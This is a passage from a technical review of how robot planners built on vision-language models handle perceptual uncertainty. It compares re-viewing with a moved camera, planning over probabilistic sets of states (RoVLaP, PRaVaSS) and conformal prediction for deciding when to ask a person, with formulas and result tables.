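The robot's next movement may happen to give the model the view it needs to correct a wrong answer. Going to the shelf lets the camera see the book from a new position, so the model can correct its mistake, but moving around doesn't reveal the bowl inside the closed cabinet. A planner can also rule out the observation that would correct the error. BKLVA, a system by Zhao and colleagues, stops planning to inspect a cup once it lists the cup's contents as known.

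The two ViPlan variants with a memory change the prompt's text but keep the same image. The warning that an earlier answer was very likely wrong appears only if the simulator rejected an action. If the model's own answers stopped the action, the prompt includes only a note that this might have been a mistake.

| Tasks solved (%) | Blocks | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 47 | 4 |
| Short answers with memory | 47 | 5 |
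| Reasoning first | 44 | 6 |
| Reasoning first with memory | 45 | 5 |

The averages barely changed, but some models improved and others got worse. On medium block tasks, InternVL3.5 38B rose from 88% to 100% with memory and short answers, while Qwen2.5-VL 72B fell from 40% to 20%. The warning probably didn't help overall because it doesn't identify the wrong answer. The model has no new visual evidence for deciding which answer to change, and if it changes a correct one, it adds a second error.

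### Moving the camera

A more direct remedy is to change what the robot sees. When *PLanAR* (2026), a planning system for robot arms, rejects a proposed grasp, it switches to the robot's wrist camera, takes a close-up and plans the grasp again.

Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, apply the idea to individual predicates. Their system, VAP-TAMP, tells the model to answer only "yes" or "no", as BKLVA does, but it uses further questions to detect doubt:

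1. The software asks about a predicate in five different wordings, such as "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup resting on the table surface?"
2. If the answers agree, it asks whether the view is good enough to answer the question. If the model says so, the software accepts the answer.
3. If the answers disagree or the view is inadequate, the model picks a direction, such as left, above or closer. The robot moves there and the software starts again.
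4. After a fixed number of views, the software stores the majority answer, even if the doubt remains.

In 100 trials with a real robot, VAP-TAMP completed 88% of its household tasks. Two other systems, OK-Robot and COWP, completed 76% and 69%. Something unexpected, such as a dropped object, happened in 72 of the 100 trials. Most of VAP-TAMP's failures came from handling objects, while the other systems failed more often because of unclear views.

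The gap is probably not due to chance, but it doesn't show how much moving the camera helped. OK-Robot doesn't move its camera to resolve doubt, but it differs from VAP-TAMP in other ways too, and COWP has no motion planning. Oloo and colleagues didn't test VAP-TAMP on the real robot with a fixed view. Their simulated experiments keep the camera fixed relative to the robot's base, but they measure how much checking preconditions and effects helps. The figures for that comparison are identical to those in *DKPROMPT*, a paper from largely the same group, so the two papers count as one result.

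The five wordings also share one image. If a glass stands outside the frame, the model may answer "yes" all five times when asked whether the way to the cup is clear. Only the question about the view can then prevent the error, and the same model answers that question, also with yes or no. The prompt at least asks whether the relevant spatial relationships are observable, which directs the model to the missing strip of table. If the model wrongly answers that the view is sufficient, the software stores NotBlocked(cup) after six consistent answers, and the arm moves towards the glass.

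## Planning with a third value or with probabilities

Robust Vision-Language Planning (RoVLaP), which Azran and colleagues built on their probabilistic grounding, gives the planner several possible versions of the kitchen instead of a single list of true and false facts. If a bowl may or may not be in a cabinet, the plan has to work in both cases. The robot can then act while some facts are still uncertain, but the software needs a probability for every fact.

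### From three answers to one probability

RoVLaP asks the VLM one question per grounded predicate and reads the probabilities of three answers: "true", "false" and "null". It turns them into one number:

$$p = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if "null" is the most probable answer} \\[4pt] \dfrac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{true}) + P(\text{false})} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Azran and colleagues offer "null" because questions about things outside the image are unlike a VLM's training data.

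The rule fixes the worst case in the earlier rescaling example, where "null" had a probability of 0.90 and rescaling still produced 98% confidence. RoVLaP would record 0.5. However, whether RoVLaP rescales depends only on which answer is most probable, so a small shift in probability can change p a lot. If "true" has 0.46, "false" 0.04 and "null" 0.50, p is 0.5. If 0.04 moves from "null" to "true", p rises to 0.50 / 0.54 = 0.93. Splitting the "null" probability evenly between the other two answers would give 0.71 and 0.73, though Azran and colleagues don't test that variant.

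A value of 0.5 is also a poor starting point for facts that are usually false. Without other information about an unseen glass, the software starts with even odds that the glass blocks the cup. A robot that acted on those odds would be far too cautious in most kitchens.

### Adding up evidence from several images

RoVLaP keeps a running probability for each fact and updates it after every image. It works with odds, which are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The update adds the logarithms of the odds:

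$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = \operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{old}}) + \operatorname{logit}(p), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds. A "null" answer has odds of 1 to 1, so it leaves the running probability unchanged.

Suppose a fact starts with a probability of 0.5 and the model gives it 0.8 three times. The odds rise from 1 to 4, then 16, then 64, and the probability ends at 64/65, or 0.985. That is reasonable for three independent pieces of evidence. But if the robot hasn't moved, the three images are nearly identical, and the second and third add almost nothing. The software still assigns 0.985, even if the model is misreading the scene.

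The same thing happens with general knowledge about kitchens. A model might assign "nothing blocks the cup" a probability of 0.95 for a black image because most cups are unblocked. Combining two such readings gives 0.997. The "null" option should prevent this if the model uses it, but the small models in the fog experiments rarely abstained on yes/no questions. Updating only after the camera has moved would remove part of the problem.

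The probabilities must also account for the robot's own actions. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, describe the standard way to track hidden facts, in which the software predicts how the latest action changed the world and then corrects the prediction with the new observation. They acknowledge that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction step, which gives wrong probabilities whenever actions change the state. RoVLaP's published update procedure also lists only the correction step.

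Suppose the software puts the probability that a cup is on the table at 0.985, and the robot then picks the cup up. From the new image, the model estimates a probability of 0.2 that the cup is on the table. If the software adds the log-odds of the two estimates, the combined probability is still 0.94. If it first accounted for nine in ten grasps succeeding, the probability would fall to about 0.10 before the new image and to 0.03 after it.

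Azran and colleagues prove that repeated readings of an unchanging scene eventually bring the true state into the set of states the planner considers. The number of readings T has to satisfy

$$T > \frac{\ln |F| - \ln \theta}{\rho \,\ln\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}}$$

Here |F| is the number of facts, θ is the total probability the set must reach, ρ is the share of images that show the least visible fact, and γ is the smallest margin by which the right answer exceeds the wrong one. The kitchen scene has 44 facts. If θ is 0.9, the least visible fact appears in half of the images, and the right answer always gets at least 0.6, the robot needs 20 readings.

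The RoVLaP paper describes the condition as the VLM being persistently better than a random guess. The formal condition is much stricter. It requires the right answer to have the higher probability in every image that shows the fact, so a model that is right 99% of the time fails it. A model that met the condition would also be right whenever the fact is visible if it were forced to answer yes or no, so the proof supports RoVLaP mainly where facts are sometimes out of view.

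### One plan for several possible states

RoVLaP calculates the probability of a state by multiplying the probabilities of its individual facts, as if they were independent. Here are the four possible states of the two fridge shelves, given a 0.60 probability that the top shelf is clear and a 0.95 probability that the bottom one is.

| Top shelf | Bottom shelf | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
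| Clear | Clear | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Not clear | Clear | 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Clear | Not clear | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Not clear | Not clear | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 1.00 |

The software keeps states, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it keeps two states. The bottom shelf is clear in both, so a plan that must work in both puts the milk there.

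The set can become very large. With 44 independent facts at 0.95 each, reaching a total probability of 0.9 takes about 110,000 states. RoVLaP shrinks the set by ruling out impossible states. Fast Downward, a widely used planning program, analyses the PDDL description and finds rules, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. RoVLaP then gives states that break a rule a probability of zero and scales up the rest.

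Azran and Keren work through an example with three facts whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, where exactly one of the first two must be true. The facts could be "the cup is in the box", "the cup is on the table" and "the glass is on the table". Without the rule, the most likely state has a probability of 0.378. With the rule, its probability rises to 0.70 and the next most likely state has 0.20, so these two states together are enough to meet a threshold of 0.8.

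RoVLaP then calls a conformant planner, which looks for one fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state in the set. For the bowl that may be hidden in a cabinet, the robot goes to the cabinet, opens it, goes to the bowl, picks it up and takes it to the sink. If the bowl was on the counter, the robot only loses the time spent opening the cabinet. If the bowl could be in any of ten closed cabinets, the robot may have to open all ten, because a fixed sequence can't stop early when the robot finds the bowl.

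The robot may already be holding the book, so the plan starts by trying to put it on the shelf. If the hand is empty, this has no effect, and the robot then fetches the book and tries again. The printed plan leaves out trips to the shelf that the paper's action descriptions require. It also relies on failed actions being harmless, which is true in this simulator but would not be true of tipping out a cup that might be full. In an earlier account, *Robust Visual Planning under Partial Observability and Perceptual Uncertainty*, Azran, Navat and Keren (2026) add that the ordinary grounding system often misread this scene after they removed its object detection.

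Sometimes no fixed plan is safe in every possible state, as when a robot must throw away empty cups and keep full ones but can't tell which kind it has. In such cases, RoVLaP lowers the threshold until the planner finds a plan. If there is a 60% chance that the cup is empty, this leaves only the "empty" state, and the robot throws the cup away, just as it would after a forced "yes". To prevent this, a designer has to set a minimum threshold and have the robot stop or get more information if the planner finds no plan at that threshold.

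During the task, RoVLaP replans if the next action's preconditions fail in at least one state in the set, if the set's total probability has fallen below the threshold, or if the plan has ended without reaching the goal. One changed answer often doesn't trigger replanning, which protects the robot when the model's answers fluctuate between images.

### How RoVLaP performed

RoVLaP was the third system in Azran and colleagues' GPT-4.1 test on ViPlan's household tasks, alongside ordinary grounding and direct planning.

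| | Simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, direct planning (%) | 20 | 7 | 33 |
| Tasks solved, ordinary grounding (%) | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| Tasks solved, RoVLaP (%) | 87 | 57 | 67 |
| First plan valid, ordinary grounding (%) | 40 | 50 | 22 |
| First plan valid, RoVLaP (%) | 67 | 50 | 22 |
| Planner calls per task, ordinary grounding | 4.4 | 6.4 | 10.3 |
| Planner calls per task, RoVLaP | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

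The improvement is large, although there were only nine hard tasks. On medium and hard tasks, RoVLaP's first plans were valid no more often than those of ordinary grounding. Its advantage on those tasks must therefore have arisen after the first plan, probably because it kept information from earlier images and didn't replan after every changed answer.

The experiment doesn't show how much "null" contributed, because RoVLaP differs from the grounding system in its use of probabilities, memory, sets of states, planner and rules for replanning. The published prompt also allows "unknown" for both systems, so ordinary grounding was not limited to yes or no. Azran and colleagues don't report a run without the third answer, or any figures on how well calibrated GPT-4.1's probabilities were.

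Fewer planner calls may not reduce planning time, because each conformant call is harder than a classical one. Azran and colleagues give no running times, but they say that the calls to the VLM, one for each fact after every action, take most of the time in practice.

### Claimed probability and actual coverage

Azran and Keren distinguish the probability the software assigns to a set of states from the set's coverage, which is how often it contains the true state. Their method, Probability-Ranked Valid State Search (PRaVaSS), builds the same kind of set as RoVLaP, and they test it much more thoroughly.

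They also correct the model's probabilities before using them. They use Platt scaling, which fits a curve on labelled images to map the model's raw confidence to a better estimate. This took 240 labelled images for stacked blocks, 200 for groceries on tables and 1,000 for household scenes. A robot's designer would need a similar collection for each new setting.

The next table shows GPT-4.1's percentage coverage after this correction, with the average number of states in brackets. One alternative marks every fact below a confidence threshold as unknown and keeps both true and false as possible values.

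| Method | Blocks | Groceries | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest state only | 79 (1) | 28 (1) | 52 (1) |
| PRaVaSS, threshold 0.9 | 93 (4) | 78 (27) | 86 (1,039) |
| PRaVaSS, threshold 0.99 | 98 (19) | 96 (248) | 94 (14,548) |
| Doubtful facts marked unknown, set to match 0.9 | 86 (3) | 70 (1,139) | 94 (30 million) |

For the groceries, the software's estimated probability that the set contained the true state averaged 91%, but the set contained it only 78% of the time. In a later run with a refitted correction, the gap for GPT-4.1 was at most 11 percentage points at thresholds from 0.9 to 0.99. Weaker models did worse even after correction. At a threshold of 0.9, the sets for block scenes contained the true state 65% of the time with Qwen3-VL-32B and 44% with Gemma 4 E2B.

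The last row shows a drawback of using a third value without probabilities. If the software lists every combination of k unknown facts, it gets up to 2<sup>k</sup> states, whereas probabilities let it drop the unlikely combinations. A few scenes with many doubtful facts account for most of the 30 million. BKLVA's encoding avoids the list by storing what is known about each fact separately.

Multiplying the probabilities as if facts were independent was a smaller problem than bad calibration. Azran and Keren simulated a shared disturbance, such as poor lighting, that corrupts many facts together. The claimed probability stayed within 4.4 points of the true one, and the sets contained the true state 84% to 98% of the time, but they grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary number of states. The single most likely state was the true one as little as 3.8% of the time. The simulation made the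 probability of each individual fact correct by design, so the results don't cover a model that is confidently wrong.

At a threshold of 0.99, PRaVaSS typically found the states in less than a millisecond. It finished within ten seconds in 97% of cases, compared with 76% for a program that lists every state. The largest scene it handled had 34 facts at that threshold and 45 at a threshold of 0.9. The kitchen scene's 44 facts would therefore be near the limit, unless the software queried only the facts that matter to the task.

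### What the sets do for plans

To plan, Azran and Keren search for the largest set of likely states from which a single plan works. They tested this on 1,200 block scenes and 600 grocery scenes, with one image per scene.

| Starting information | Blocks: plans that worked (%) | Groceries: plans that worked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest state only | 16.7 | 70.7 |
| Doubtful facts marked unknown | 16.8 | 73.3 |
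| PRaVaSS, fewer rules about impossible states | 16.2 | 73.2 |
| PRaVaSS, all rules | 32.6 | 80.0 |

Planning from the true state worked in every block scene and in 95% of the grocery scenes. With fewer rules about impossible states (third row), keeping several states didn't help with blocks and helped only a little with groceries, so most of the gain depends on combining probabilities with knowledge of what can't happen.

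The block figures are hard to reconcile with the coverage results. The most likely state was the true one in 79% of block scenes, and plans from the true state always worked, yet plans from the most likely state worked only 16.7% of the time. The two experiments must have counted different images or facts, so the doubling on blocks is weaker evidence than the smaller gain on groceries.

PRaVaSS again improved planning on blocks with all five open models. On groceries, Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 31% to 69%, but two small Gemma models stayed at about 10%. Their probabilities contained too little information for any method to use, and the planner ran out of time in 52% of cases with one of these models.

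The likeliest-state baseline ignores "null" and assigns every fact a value, as a test of forced choice would. But it also discards all the other probabilities, so the comparison can't show what "null" adds.

Azran and Keren ran a smaller experiment that comes closer, at least for the planner's side of the problem. They used 115 household tasks, each with two to six relevant facts hidden, such as an object's location. They gave every hidden fact a probability of 0.5 and fixed all other facts at the same values for every method. Planning from one likely state succeeded in 72% of tasks, marking the hidden facts as unknown in 90%, and PRaVaSS in 93%. After the software revealed one hidden fact, the rates rose to 80%, 93% and 97%.

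Here the methods received identical information and differed only in whether the planner could keep more than one possibility open. Forcing each hidden fact into one value lowered performance by about 20 percentage points. Allowing a plain "unknown" recovered most of that loss. The further gain from PRaVaSS before the reveal was small enough to be chance, partly because the probabilities were all 0.5 and so added little information. The hidden facts were also artificial, so the experiment doesn't measure whether a VLM would have said "unknown" about the right ones.

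PRaVaSS also took longer because it tried more sets before settling on one. It spent an average of 155 seconds per task in the planner, compared with 70 seconds for marking facts as unknown and the few seconds it takes to open a cabinet.

### When to ask a person

A robot can also ask someone in the room, but it has to decide when to ask, because a robot that asks about everything is of little use. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a system in which a language model scores several possible next actions and a method called conformal prediction removes the implausible ones. The robot takes the remaining action if there is only one and asks a person to choose if there are several.

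Conformal prediction can be applied to yes/no facts in the same way:

1. The engineer collects n labelled questions and records a score for each, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
2. The engineer picks an acceptable error rate α, sorts the scores from low to high, and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. This is the cutoff q.
3. For a new question, the software keeps every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

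The set of answers C that remains then satisfies

$$P(\text{right answer} \in C) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Suppose there are 99 labelled questions and α is 0.1, so the cutoff is the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, the software keeps answers with a probability of at least 0.3. For the bottom shelf, at 0.95, only "yes" remains, so the robot goes ahead. For the top shelf, at 0.60, both "yes" and "no" remain, which amounts to "unknown", so the robot asks.

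The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, but the cutoff becomes looser and the robot asks more often. It does require the new question to come from the same source as the labelled ones, an assumption called exchangeability. If the engineer collected clear photographs and the robot later works from cropped or dark ones, the guarantee no longer applies. A robot's images also depend on its earlier decisions, because it chooses where to go. For robots that follow route instructions, *ENCP* (2026) addresses this dependence by normalising the scores within each episode.

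For yes/no facts, a model that is right 95% of the time already meets a 90% guarantee when forced to answer, so at that level the method would never keep both "yes" and "no". It could keep neither answer if the cutoff were 0.35, because each would then need a probability of at least 0.65 and the top shelf's are 0.60 and 0.40. The software therefore also has to treat an empty set as doubt.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all questions. Always answering "no" about the kitchen scene is right 89% of the time, so it almost satisfies a 90% guarantee while missing every obstruction. One remedy is to calculate separate cutoffs for true and false statements, which requires enough labelled examples of each.

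A guarantee for each fact is weaker than one for the whole scene. To be 90% sure that all 44 sets contain the right answer, the engineer can divide the allowed error by 44. That requires at least 439 labelled questions. With only that many, the cutoff is the worst score among them, so the robot will ask a great deal. Calibrating on whole scenes may work better. Azran and Keren leave this kind of calibration for their sets of states to future work. In their results for the groceries, a threshold of 0.95 gave 85% coverage with 64 states, and 0.99 gave 96% with 248, which suggests that 90% coverage would take a threshold and a number of states between those.

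Later work has extended the idea. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies it to teams, where an uncertain robot can ask other robots for help as well as people. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller sets, and reports that its robots need help less often than those using other methods. *Conformal Prediction and MLLM aided Uncertainty Quantification in Scene Graph Generation* (2025) comes closest to planner predicates, because the edges of a scene graph are relations such as "on". But a scene graph model typically chooses one relation from a long list, which is a different task from deciding whether a glass blocks a cup.

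Most of these methods read the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into logical formulas with a correctness guarantee, cites a 2024 method that doesn't need the probabilities. Such methods generally ask the model the same question many times and count the answers, which multiplies the number of model calls.

### Looking again, planning for both cases, or asking

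The three responses to doubt have different costs, and each can be too cautious in its own way.

| | Look again | Plan that is safe either way | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A movement and new model calls for each view | A longer search, and sometimes unnecessary actions | A person's attention, and a wait for the answer |
| Token probabilities | Not needed if the model can report doubt in words | Needed to rank the states, but not for a plain "unknown" | Usually needed, or else many repeated calls |
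| Too much caution | Inspecting cups that are plainly empty | Opening cabinets for no reason, or finding no plan | Constant questions |
| No help when | No available view shows the fact | The possible states require opposite actions | Nobody is there, or the person doesn't know either |

BKLVA and VAP-TAMP take the first approach. RoVLaP and PRaVaSS take the second, and neither can yet plan a movement just to learn something, although both papers list this as future work. A robot that could do both would open the one cabinet when that takes little effort, and go and look when there are ten.

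Asking a person about every doubtful fact can mean a lot of questions. If 5% of the model's answers about the kitchen scene are doubtful, the software will ask about two questions per reading, and about 24 over a ten-step plan with a full reading after every step. Most of those facts won't affect the plan, so the software could first check whether a doubtful fact changes what the robot should do, and ask only if it does.

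The reason for the doubt also limits which actions can resolve it. Looking again can't settle whether a cup sticking halfway out of a box counts as "inside", because the predicate is vague, but a person can decide.

*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) tests two policies for robots that have to find the object a person means. One is a fixed rule: conformal prediction produces a list of candidate regions, and the robot confirms them until it finds the target. The other searches over sequences of actions and weighs the information each would provide against penalties for acting and for interacting with the person. A planner for cups and glasses could use the same calculation to decide whether to move its camera or ask a person, if its estimates of what each would reveal were reasonably accurate.
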